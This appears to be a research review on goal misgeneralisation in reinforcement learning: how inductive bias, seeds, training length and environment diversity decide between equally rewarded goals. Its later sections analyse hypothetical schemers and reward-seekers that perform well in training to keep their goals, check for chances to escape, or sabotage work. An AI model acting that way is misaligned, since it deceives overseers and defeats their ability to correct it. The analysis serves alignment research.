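*Spurious Tool Use* leaves open whether the threshold would be the same with more training. No published study appears to have repeated the dish world's test of longer training with either grid-world agents or language models. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments, but it focuses on the sequence of training stages. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests that future work try regret-based training on faulty rewards, where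 nobody knows exactly how closely the reward tracks the intended goal.

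## What decides between goals that earn the same reward

If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, a mouse earns the same reward whether it learns to go to the cheese or to the corner. Reward therefore can't explain which one it chooses when the cheese is in the middle of the maze. Its choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which can come from the network's design, the form in which it receives information, its starting weights and the details of the update rule. In the dish maze, for example, showing the agent the dish's position in six grids instead of one made it much more likely to pursue the dish. Earlier training and luck also affect which goal the agent learns.

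### Preferences between objects that training never compared

Brown and Young studied these influences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. In the simplest version, the maze contained no other object, so going to red things, going to crosses and going to any object earned the same reward. The separating share for any two of these goals was zero.

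The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a distractor, a second object that earned no reward, in at least some of their training. Rewards in the mazes with a distractor distinguished the goal from that object, but from few other possible goals.

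The tests used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or one of two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in training told them how to choose. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

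P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs of objects predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. So although reward did not determine these choices, the agents mostly made them consistently, as if they had a goal.

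Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross went for crosses over red things. An exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which went for red things over diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents ignored most of the objects in the tests, although those trained on more varied features pursued more of them.

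Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even after 3 million steps without reward for either feature. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent showed little interest in the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the final preferences considerably, but it made no strong difference when the objects had nothing in common.

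### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, w, and simulates training on those. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The table S sets how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. An agent alone in a maze with the object reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

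The simulation adjusts w to make reaching the training object more likely, with a term of strength τ that favours some randomness. If it runs long enough, it stops when the object's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage starts from the first stage's final values. If the new object is already valuable because it shares a feature with the old one, there is less left to learn, so the new feature gains less.

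The table shows the results of applying this rule to the values of S and τ that Brown and Young fitted to their data. All preferences start at zero for simplicity, and each stage runs until it stops.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
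| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent in the third row has just finished training on red crosses, but it values crosses less than half as much as an agent trained only on red crosses does. It pursues red crosses mostly because they are red. Both of the two-stage agents would go to a red cross in an otherwise empty maze, but they would choose differently between a blue cross and a blue diamond.

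The method has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% on a measure that ignores episodes where the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data Brown and Young used to fit the method, but the method's error was only slightly higher for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents far better than chance.

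A version of the method that used only the last stage of training was right 77.28% of the time. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right 87.10% of the time, almost as often as the full method. Earlier training therefore mattered a lot in these experiments, but the order of the stages accounted for little of the overall variation.

Brown and Young used only one kind of network, which other research has found to favour shape over colour, so a different design might have different preferences. They also trained only one agent for each training history, so their results cannot show how much an agent's preferences would change if the same training were repeated.

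### When only the random seed changes

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went for the gem, apparently because they had learned colour and not shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by repeating the same training many times. They used a simpler 5-by-5 maze, in which training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

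In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents on the yellow line and changed only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it sees. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, though both groups could navigate well.

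The explanation turned out to involve color and to have little to do with shape. A digital image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either red or green. An agent that has learned to look for green will be attracted to a green line, which can look like a preference for lines. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred red lines and half preferred green lines. This color preference explained about half of the variation in how the agents chose between the gem and the red line, so something else also affected that choice.

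Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained a few agents would probably never see this preference, but if one of them had it, the developer could easily think it was typical. Developers of large models usually cannot afford to repeat a full training run.

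Random seeds and stable biases can both affect which goal an agent learns. The network's design can make some goals much more likely than others, as with the preference for crosses, while chance determines which of the likely goals a particular run produces. Within each of these experiments, every agent had the same amount of compute, so compute cannot explain the differences between them.

### The starting model as a tie-breaker

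A language model begins RL with habits and knowledge from pretraining, so its starting point probably matters more than that of a maze agent with random weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that when many policies solve a task equally well, RL tends to find the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence, even when training includes no penalty for moving away from it.

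The reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it sees a picture of a handwritten 4 and earns a reward for naming any even digit. At first it answers 4 with probability 30%, 2 and 8 with 10% each, and odd digits the rest of the time. If training keeps only the rewarded answers, their probabilities rise to 60%, 20% and 20%. The model now always earns the reward, but it is still three times as likely to answer 4 as 2. Supervised training with 8 as the fixed label could instead have taught it to always answer 8.

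Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest to the starting one that always passes. Real neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, RL preserved old skills much better than supervised training that reached the same score on the new task. If the result carries over to goals, a model will tend to keep the goal it has when RL starts, whether proxy or intended, as long as that goal already earns full reward.

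Supervised training provides similar evidence. A model trained on a narrow task with harmful content may start to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how badly a model would behave on particular questions from its internal activity on those questions before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, but found no strong run that behaved better on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. Changing the schedule did not remove the starting model's influence on later behavior.

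### Whether longer training can choose by other routes

There is a serious objection to the claim that extra compute on fixed environments cannot select between goals that earn the same reward, because reward is not the only thing that changes a network. If some other influence pushes consistently in one direction, a longer run gives it more time to act, and it could remove one of the goals.

*Weight decay* may help decide between goals that earn the same reward. Many training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, so parts of the network that don't help to earn reward may fade. Suppose a model collects gold coins and would also collect gold cups, but never meets a cup. If it has separate machinery for recognising cups, decay could eventually erase it. But if it recognises coins with a general gold detector, reward maintains that detector, and decay might instead erase any machinery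 that would have excluded cups. Decay favours networks that earn reward with smaller weights, and these need not have the intended goal.

The speed of weight decay also depends on the settings. With a learning rate of one in a million and a decay strength of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only about 0.01%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested how weight decay affects a model's skill at maths. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a single maths problem. Its scores on other problems kept rising even after it could solve that problem almost every time. This resembled *grokking*, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, often with the help of weight decay. But weight decay made no significant difference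 to this model, which scored 71.8% on a standard set of maths problems without it and 71.4% with it.

*Gradient noise* is harder to assess. Each update uses a random batch of attempts, so the weights keep moving a little even when the reward can no longer improve. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggested that this movement favours simple goals. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more combinations of weights produce it, and training is more likely to reach one. The post did not test this idea, and a commenter thought the order in which a network learns things was probably more important.

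Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give this idea a mathematical form. They study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, it prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

nG + λ ln n

where G is the average regret of the policies there and λ measures their complexity. The complexity is lower when more of the nearby weights perform almost as well.

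If two policies have equal regret, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. For a difference of 1, the odds are a million to one after a million episodes, and doubling the run doubles them. In this theory, more training therefore selects between policies that earn the same reward, but the effect is weak compared with that of reward. A regret difference of 0.0001 would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³ over the second million episodes. Because the effect favours the simpler goal, longer training makes the problem worse if the proxy is simpler than the intended goal.

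Elliott and colleagues trained agents in an open grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in others. A typical agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner while collecting any cheese on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over these three stages, the estimated complexity of the agent rose from about 28 to 126 and then 329. After the agents had learned to find the cheese, the estimate gradually fell in every run while their behaviour hardly changed, apparently because the networks were finding simpler ways to do the same thing.

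This is good evidence that training continues to change a network after its reward has levelled off. It does not show that the goal changed, because the episodes covered every possible position of the mouse and the cheese, which left no unfamiliar situation to test. No one has proved that ordinary training follows the theory of the idealised learner. An older theoretical paper, *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021), points to a different tendency, in which one family of RL methods favours the more random of several optimal policies. Such methods would tend to keep a mixture of behaviours instead of settling on the simplest.

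Updates can change a language model consistently even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the limit on the size of each update amplifies tendencies the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the pretraining data included the test problems and the updates helped the model retrieve what it had memorised.

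Models from two other families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) interprets the conflicting findings as a sign that this kind of training is poorly understood. If amplification explains the results, extra compute could strengthen a goal that was already common in the model's behaviour, even if the reward didn't favour it. Extra compute would then be a poor way to replace that goal with a better one.

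### Length penalties and the cost of scheming

A *length penalty* differs from these influences because it works through reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.1 in proportion to how much of its allowed length it uses. If one goal requires slightly more reasoning than another, it then earns slightly less reward in every episode.

This matters for schemers, which have to work out that performing well in training serves their long-term goal. Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation this reasoning takes by imagining a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to perform well takes ten steps, and the network can't start on the task until it has decided, the schemer loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. It would need more computation to check whether it is time to escape,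 especially if developers set traps, or to secretly sabotage its work.

Carlsmith compares this with the main saving a schemer might make. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could pick one that is very simple to represent. He estimates that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, would take at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a very large model's parameters. A schemer's extra computation is a thousand times larger as a percentage, so he guesses that it outweighs the saving. But percentages of computation and parameters are not directly comparable, which he partly acknowledges by asking for better estimates of how one trades off against the other.

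He also notes that this disadvantage could shrink if the model can reason about several things in parallel, or remember its decision instead of making it again for every input. He thinks both effects could easily be outweighed by larger influences, such as how much space the model has for written reasoning or when the developers stop training.

Under the length penalty above, if scheming adds 0.1% of the allowed length to every answer, it reduces the reward by 0.0001 per episode. In the earlier two-policy model, a gap of that size would take about 4.6 million episodes to bring odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the schemer down to even. Without a length penalty, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not it contains a few sentences of scheming, so the gap may be exactly zero.

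*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* therefore guesses that such costs don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its 75% prediction that scheming would survive a similar amount of RL is for an experiment that would start with a model that writes a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning. The author expects the passage to survive partly because the training algorithm explores poorly. If every attempt in a group opens with the passage, comparing their rewards cannot favour leaving it out.

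Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the prediction remains a guess. A different kind of inductive bias is more promising, according to the post. The same weights produce a model's short answers and its long reasoning, so training it to behave well in one should make it somewhat more likely to behave well in the other. Developers could use this to influence reasoning they do not score directly, although according to the post, strong enough selection for scheming would overcome the effect.

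### Behaviour after reward has levelled off

The most direct way to test the objection would be to track a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations long after its reward had stopped rising. The closest available evidence is about skill. In the one-problem experiment, accuracy on the training problem levelled off before step 100, but the model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, the average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

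Much of this late change depended on an *entropy bonus*, a term that encourages varied output whether or not it earns reward. Without it, Wang and colleagues found little improvement after about step 150. The bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score on one benchmark from 36.0% to 63.4%. Some of the gains from this kind of training come from learning to present answers in the expected format, so they don't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

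The model's behaviour on the training problem also changed. By step 1,860, it was mixing correct working with long stretches of gibberish in several languages, but it still reached the right answer. Its solutions to other problems remained readable. This shows how much behaviour can change when reward does not distinguish between the alternatives. The example is imperfect because accuracy was almost 100%, not exactly 100%, and the model could still learn from the few failures.

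Those failures become rarer as training goes on. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained language-model agents on groups of 32 attempts at each task, and the share of groups with a learning signal shrank once the average reward passed 0.99. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes runs in which the model keeps drifting from its starting point because the penalty for drifting is too weak. In these runs, the training reward rises while performance on tests outside the training set falls.

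None of these studies measured goals, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to track which of two equally rewarded goals a model pursues after its reward has levelled off. Brown and Young, citing research on grokking, say that much longer training might weaken the biases they found, but they did not try it. Testing this in their mazes would take little compute. An experimenter could keep training an agent on red crosses for a hundred times as long, test at intervals whether it still prefers blue crosses to red diamonds, and repeat the run with different seeds and with and without weight decay.

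## Which kinds of environment diversity separate goals

When a model stops improving on a fixed set of tasks, developers often add new environments instead of training on the old ones for many times longer. Whether the new environments help separate two goals depends on what they change. A thousand more mazes with the cheese in the corner would make a mouse better at navigating, but seeking the cheese would earn the same reward in those mazes as seeking the corner.

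### Attempts, tasks and worlds

Researchers use *environment scaling* to mean at least three different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what a developer adds to training. *Trajectory scaling* adds attempts at largely the same tasks, as when a coding model tries each bug a hundred times instead of ten. *Task scaling* adds tasks under the same rules, such as new bugs to fix with the same tools. The paper uses *environment scaling* only for adding worlds with different rules, which may change the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives.

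They also require the agent to be able to notice the difference. For two environments E and E′, they define

d(E, E′) = sup D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback, P is the probability of each record under a policy π, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The supremum (sup) is the largest difference that any policy in a chosen set can produce. If it is zero, the two environments are indistinguishable under those policies, even if their code differs.

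This avoids counting duplicates, but two environments can be far apart in d without separating two goals. Repainting the walls of a maze changes what the mouse observes, so d is above zero. But if the cheese stays in the corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner still earn the same reward. The table applies the three kinds of scaling to mazes that start with the cheese in the corner.

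| Change to the mazes | Kind of scaling | Does it separate the cheese from the corner? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt each maze 100 times instead of 10 | More attempts | No |
| Start the mouse from other squares | More tasks | No |
| Put the cheese on other squares | More tasks | Yes, wherever the mouse can reach it |
| Add ice, on which the mouse slides until it hits a wall | New rules | No |
| Make the cheese roll out of the corner | New rules | Yes, if it leaves before the mouse can arrive |

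None of the three kinds of diversity is guaranteed to separate goals, and new rules are not necessarily better than new tasks. Moving the cheese separates the goals even though it changes only a starting condition. Adding ice changes how every move works but doesn't separate them.

Zhang and colleagues recommend judging a collection of environments by more than its size, including whether the environments run reliably, whether the feedback is consistent, how widely the rules vary, how complex the environments are and how cheaply developers can produce them. A collection could do well on all of these criteria without separating a particular pair of goals. But they also recommend being able to vary one component while holding the others fixed, which a developer would need to do to break a suspected link between two goals.

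The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines diversity as broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. It warns that agents may learn surface patterns if their environments are too similar. This kind of coverage would include the position of the cheese only if someone thought to vary it.

### Ten thousand mazes or a hundred

Suppose one developer trains a mouse on 10,000 mazes, all with the cheese in the top-left corner. Another uses 100 mazes but puts the cheese on a random open square in each. Both use the same network and compute, and train for a million episodes.

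The larger set has a hundred times as many mazes but no separating episodes, so reward cannot select between the two goals. In the smaller set of 100 mazes, the cheese lands in the corner in about one. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of ordinary mazes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner world. At that rate, they would do so in about 18 more of the 100 mazes, leaving about 80 that separate the goals. Those mazes would provide about 800,000 separating episodes, which would let reward select between the goals.

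The smaller set has a different weakness, because the mouse attempts each maze 10,000 times and could memorise a route through each one without learning to look for cheese. More variety would make memorising harder. So the number of mazes matters once some of them separate the goals, but the number alone doesn't show whether any do.

The number of environments can also grow quickly without helping to separate two goals. A generator with ten wall patterns, ten colour schemes, ten starting squares and ten maze sizes can produce 10,000 combinations, but if the cheese is always in the corner, α is zero across all of them. If the developer adds a setting that puts the cheese either in the corner or on another square the mouse can reach, the number of combinations only doubles, but α rises from zero to one half.

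The other settings may still separate the cheese from other proxies, such as anything yellow if the colours vary, or a fixed sequence of moves if the starting square varies. In CoinRun, varied layouts did not stop agents from running past the coin, but randomising its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The number of environments can therefore be a misleading measure, like total compute, because both can grow indefinitely while two goals continue to earn the same reward. To separate the goals, the variation must let an agent achieve one without the other.

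### Experiments that add environments

Several recent papers compare new environments with more training on old ones, or divide a fixed budget among different numbers of environments. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Training on 400 new environments instead raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Each environment is a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers.

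The new environments thus produced about seven times the gain with less than a third of the compute, but unlike the old problems, they also got harder as the model improved. Once the model solved 90% of the hardest current problems of some type, the program generated harder ones. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty fixed at a low level in a separate test with sorting and multiplication, the share of prompts with mixed rewards eventually fell to zero. Some of the advantage of the 400 environments may therefore come from adjusting the difficulty.

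A cleaner comparison used sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing the smaller ones, with otherwise identical training. The researchers trained four models on each set and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments outside the training sets. Larger sets consistently led to better scores. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on smaller sets did not run out of them.

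In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for programming. Increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little. They then compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind, writing a program that fits given examples, with training on 5,000 of those and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's input, predicting its output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The model trained on the mixture did better on maths benchmarks. On coding benchmarks, it was slightly less likely to be right in a single attempt, but more likely to find a correct answer within ten.

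*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the effects of new tasks and new worlds separately. The model works as a courier in a simulated city, where it chooses orders and manages its time, money and energy. Every run had 2,400 attempts. Increasing the pool of possible shifts in one city from 200 to 144,000 raised the courier's income by 47%, and increasing the number of training cities from one to eight raised it by 61%.

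The pool sizes exaggerate how much more variety the model actually met. Each run drew 300 shifts at random and made eight attempts at each. The expected number of different shifts from a pool of size P is

P × [1 − (1 − 1/P)³⁰⁰]

The smallest pool supplied about 156 different shifts and the largest about 300, so a pool 720 times as large supplied less than twice as many. The comparison of cities did not specifically test performance in unfamiliar ones, so some of the gain could come from practice in cities that also appeared in the test.

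In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain from more data than from more environments. They built tasks in 110 computer environments (94 imitation web applications and 16 desktop applications). Using RL to compare different numbers of environments would have been too expensive, so they used supervised fine-tuning, training their model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. With about 3,000 attempts in total, going from 10 environments to 80 improved the score modestly, and doubling the number of attempts across the same 80 environments improved it substantially more.

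Wang and colleagues did not train on 6,000 attempts from the original 10 environments, so their three settings cannot establish their conclusion that more data cannot replace more environments. Their comparison also provides no direct evidence about selection by reward, because the model was imitating examples.

*Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play synthetic games with a keyboard and mouse, then tested them in Minecraft, which was not a training game. Each run divided 25,600 episodes equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 games. More games led to better transfer. Compute may have differed between runs, because episodes could differ in length.

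Ouyang and colleagues tested only one set of games of each size, so the number of games and their content changed together. Going from four games to eight added a sword duel, for example, and combat makes up two-thirds of the paper's full Minecraft benchmark. Some of the gain may come from adding games relevant to the benchmark, and a different set of the same size might have helped less.

### Why better transfer need not mean a better goal

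These experiments all measure skill rather than goals. A model that learned to pursue a proxy can score well in a new environment if the proxy still earns reward there. Zeng and colleagues chose their 50 test environments at random from the same collection as the training environments. If a developer split the 10,000 corner mazes into training and test sets this way, a mouse that sought the corner could score perfectly on every test maze.

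Two goals can earn the same reward in every environment of a collection. The rewards in *CUA-Gym* check only the final state of the computer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state. A model that takes care throughout and one that only cares about the final state could therefore earn the same reward in all 110 environments. Adding another thousand environments with the same kind of check would not separate these two goals.

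Changing the reward can sometimes correct behavior that adding environments cannot. In *DeliveryGym*, no city directly deducts earnings for running a red light. After training on earnings alone, the courier ran 1.8 red lights and hit 2.8 obstacles per shift. Kang and colleagues then added penalties for both to the training reward, without adding any cities, and violations fell by 62% and collisions by 54%. Income, measured without the penalties, rose by 14%. Avoiding these incidents therefore seems to have raised income indirectly, although training on earnings alone had not taught the courier to avoid them.

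The games in *Player-1* have randomised colours, camera positions, layouts and responses to the controls. This variation can separate some goals but not others. If enemies were originally red, changing their colour would make an agent that shoots red things earn less reward than one that shoots enemies. But if enemies were also the only things that moved, an agent that shoots anything that moves would still earn the same reward as one that shoots enemies.

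Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not studied whether training methods that maximise diversity prevent goal misgeneralization. They suggested that such methods may help to the extent that they increase training on levels that distinguish between goals. The experiments on skill are consistent with this suggestion but do not test it.

### How to test diversity's effect on goals

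An experiment on goals could take part of its design from the experiments on skill. For example, *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) uses 7,680 training samples in every run and tests generalisation on the same 30 held-out environments. The experiment on goals would also have to vary the number of environments independently of the share of episodes that separate the goals. Otherwise, a larger set of environments might do better just because it contained more separating episodes.

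An experimenter could train four groups of mice on versions of the corner maze, for a million episodes per group. Two groups would train on 100 mazes each and two on 10,000 each. In each pair, one group would have the cheese away from the corner, but still within reach, in 10% of its mazes.

| Number of mazes | Cheese always in the corner | Cheese elsewhere in 10% of mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Reward cannot favour the cheese | Reward favours the cheese in 10 mazes, which the mouse might memorise |
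| 10,000 | Reward cannot favour the cheese | Reward favours the cheese in 1,000 mazes, which are harder to memorise |

Based on the argument so far, more mazes should help mainly when some of them separate the goals. Training mice on 10,000 corner mazes probably wouldn't teach them to go to the cheese wherever it is. If the mazes do separate the goals, training on 1,000 of them should work better than training on 10.

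The experimenter would have to hold several other things fixed:

- the network, its starting weights and the training algorithm
- the form in which the mouse sees the maze
- the total compute, including the lengths of episodes
- the difficulty of the mazes and the share of groups with mixed rewards

After training, the mice would run through new mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the experimenter would record how often the mice reached the cheese and how often the corner. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the difference was due to chance. Extending some runs to ten times as many episodes would let the experimenter compare the effect of diversity with that of compute.

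A similar experiment with language models could build on the maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. One model would train on 1,000 questions from a single subject and another on 50 questions from each of 20 subjects, with A always the correct answer. The second set would be much more diverse but would still reward choosing A as much as solving the problem. It could make the habit of choosing A more general, because the model would practise it in more contexts. Two further models would train on the same two sets with the options shuffled in 10% of the questions. All four models would be tested on shuffled questions from subjects outside the training sets.

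### When compute predicts selection by association

Larger runs probably tend to include more environments, because models stop improving on small sets. When Wang and colleagues used RL on 1,400 or 3,000 tasks, scores levelled off fairly close to where they began, while a run on 12,000 tasks reached a higher peak and showed no sign of levelling off. So a developer with a large compute budget has good reason to find more tasks. If the largest runs also have the most varied environments, someone who knew only each run's compute might be able to guess which runs selected more strongly between goals.

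A simple model shows why this could work. Suppose each environment independently has a 1% chance of separating a particular pair of goals. The chance that at least one does is then about 10% in a set of 10 environments and 98% in a set of 400. If training divides its episodes equally among the environments, the average share of episodes that separate the goals is 1% in both cases, but a share of zero is much less likely with the larger set.

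Independence is a strong assumption, because developers often produce many environments from the same template. Suppose the 400 environments come from only five templates, and all the environments from a given template either separate the two goals or don't. The chance that at least one environment separates them then falls from 98% to about 5%, because there are only five independent chances instead of 400.

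More compute also does not necessarily mean stronger selection when the extra compute is used for something other than new situations. In the *RLVE* comparison, the run that stayed on the old problems used more than three times as much compute. Conversely, a small run with regret-based training might select more strongly than a much larger ordinary run.

Faulty scoring can make the association misleading in a worse way. Compute, diversity and the separating share could all rise while training pushes the model towards the wrong goal, if every new environment uses a grader that rewards the same kind of mistake.

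Incentives could weaken the association further. If regulators or customers accepted a large amount of RL compute as evidence of well-chosen goals, a developer could supply that evidence by repeating old episodes, without finding situations where the intended goal and a proxy earn different rewards.

Developers may be unable to create such situations even if they try. For example, a reward-seeker that expects every training environment to score it correctly may do what the developers want in all of them. In that case, adding more such environments would not lower its reward.

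## Goals that match the intended one throughout training

When the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner earns full reward by luck. The mouse does nothing to keep the cheese there, so a developer can separate the two by moving the cheese. A reward-seeker earns full reward by working out what each environment rewards and doing that, so its behaviour changes with the environment. The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add situations where it diverges from the intended goal, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this may fail against a reward-seeker.

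### Accidental and maintained matches

The match between the corner and the cheese is *accidental*, because it depends only on how the developer built the mazes. A match is *maintained* if the system itself understands that it is in training and chooses its behaviour to preserve the match. The mouse in the grid-world experiments is far too simple to do this, but the table includes hypothetical mice that could.

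| Situation | Corner-seeker | Capable reward-seeker | Capable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is in the corner | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese |
| The cheese is elsewhere | Goes to the corner and loses reward | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese |
| The scoring program mistakes a nearby dish for cheese | Goes to the corner | Goes to the dish | Probably goes to the dish |
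| Nobody is scoring, and the mouse knows it | Goes to the corner | Hard to predict | Pursues its own goal if it sees a good opportunity |

Moving the cheese lowers the reward of the mouse that seeks the corner, but not of the other two. Those two depart from the intended goal only when the scoring is wrong or absent, and reward does not correct them in either case.

The difference in reward between two policies, which gives the direction in which an episode pushes, makes the difficulty precise. If T is the reward that training actually pays, then in every environment θ,

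Vᵀ(intended; θ) − Vᵀ(reward-seeker; θ) ≤ 0

for an ideal reward-seeker, because it always chooses the behaviour that earns the most reward. The difference is zero when the intended behaviour earns the maximum and negative when faulty scoring pays more for something else. No added environment can make it positive. The same is true of a schemer for as long as it judges that maximising reward is the best route to power.

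Real systems fall short of this ideal. A reward-seeker that misjudges how an episode will be scored may lose reward, which makes that episode a separating one. How often this happens depends on the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the separating share for a maintained match can shrink as the system becomes more capable, even in the same environments.

### Motives that fit training about equally well

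Reward is only one of several things that such a system might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) compares motives by their behavioural fitness, meaning how well the behaviour they produce secures them influence over what the AI does in deployment. It describes three families that can come close to the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* want this influence itself, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward.
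- Schemers want something that the influence would let them achieve later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that together produce highly fit behaviour.

Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every context, so training can reinforce it far more often than a motive that matters in only a few environments. But unlike a fitness-seeker, a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should perform well.

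Even among fitness-seekers, training may be unable to choose. One might want a high reward for the whole episode, while another wants each of its actions to receive as much reinforcement as possible. In basic policy-gradient training, the reinforcement for the action at step t depends on its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a coding model takes 50 actions and then earns a single reward of 1 because its program passes the tests. If γ is 1, all 50 actions have a return of 1, which is also the reward for the episode, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end, so a training run could contain millions of episodes without distinguishing these motives.

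Caring about the current action's score and caring about the episode's total score can lead to different behavior if developers score actions separately. Suppose an action raises its own score by 0.3 but lowers the next action's score by 0.5, and each score affects only the update for its own action. A system that cares about the current action's score would take this action, while one that cares about the total would not. The difference could matter for safety, because Redwood Research considers it nearly impossible to seize power with a single action.

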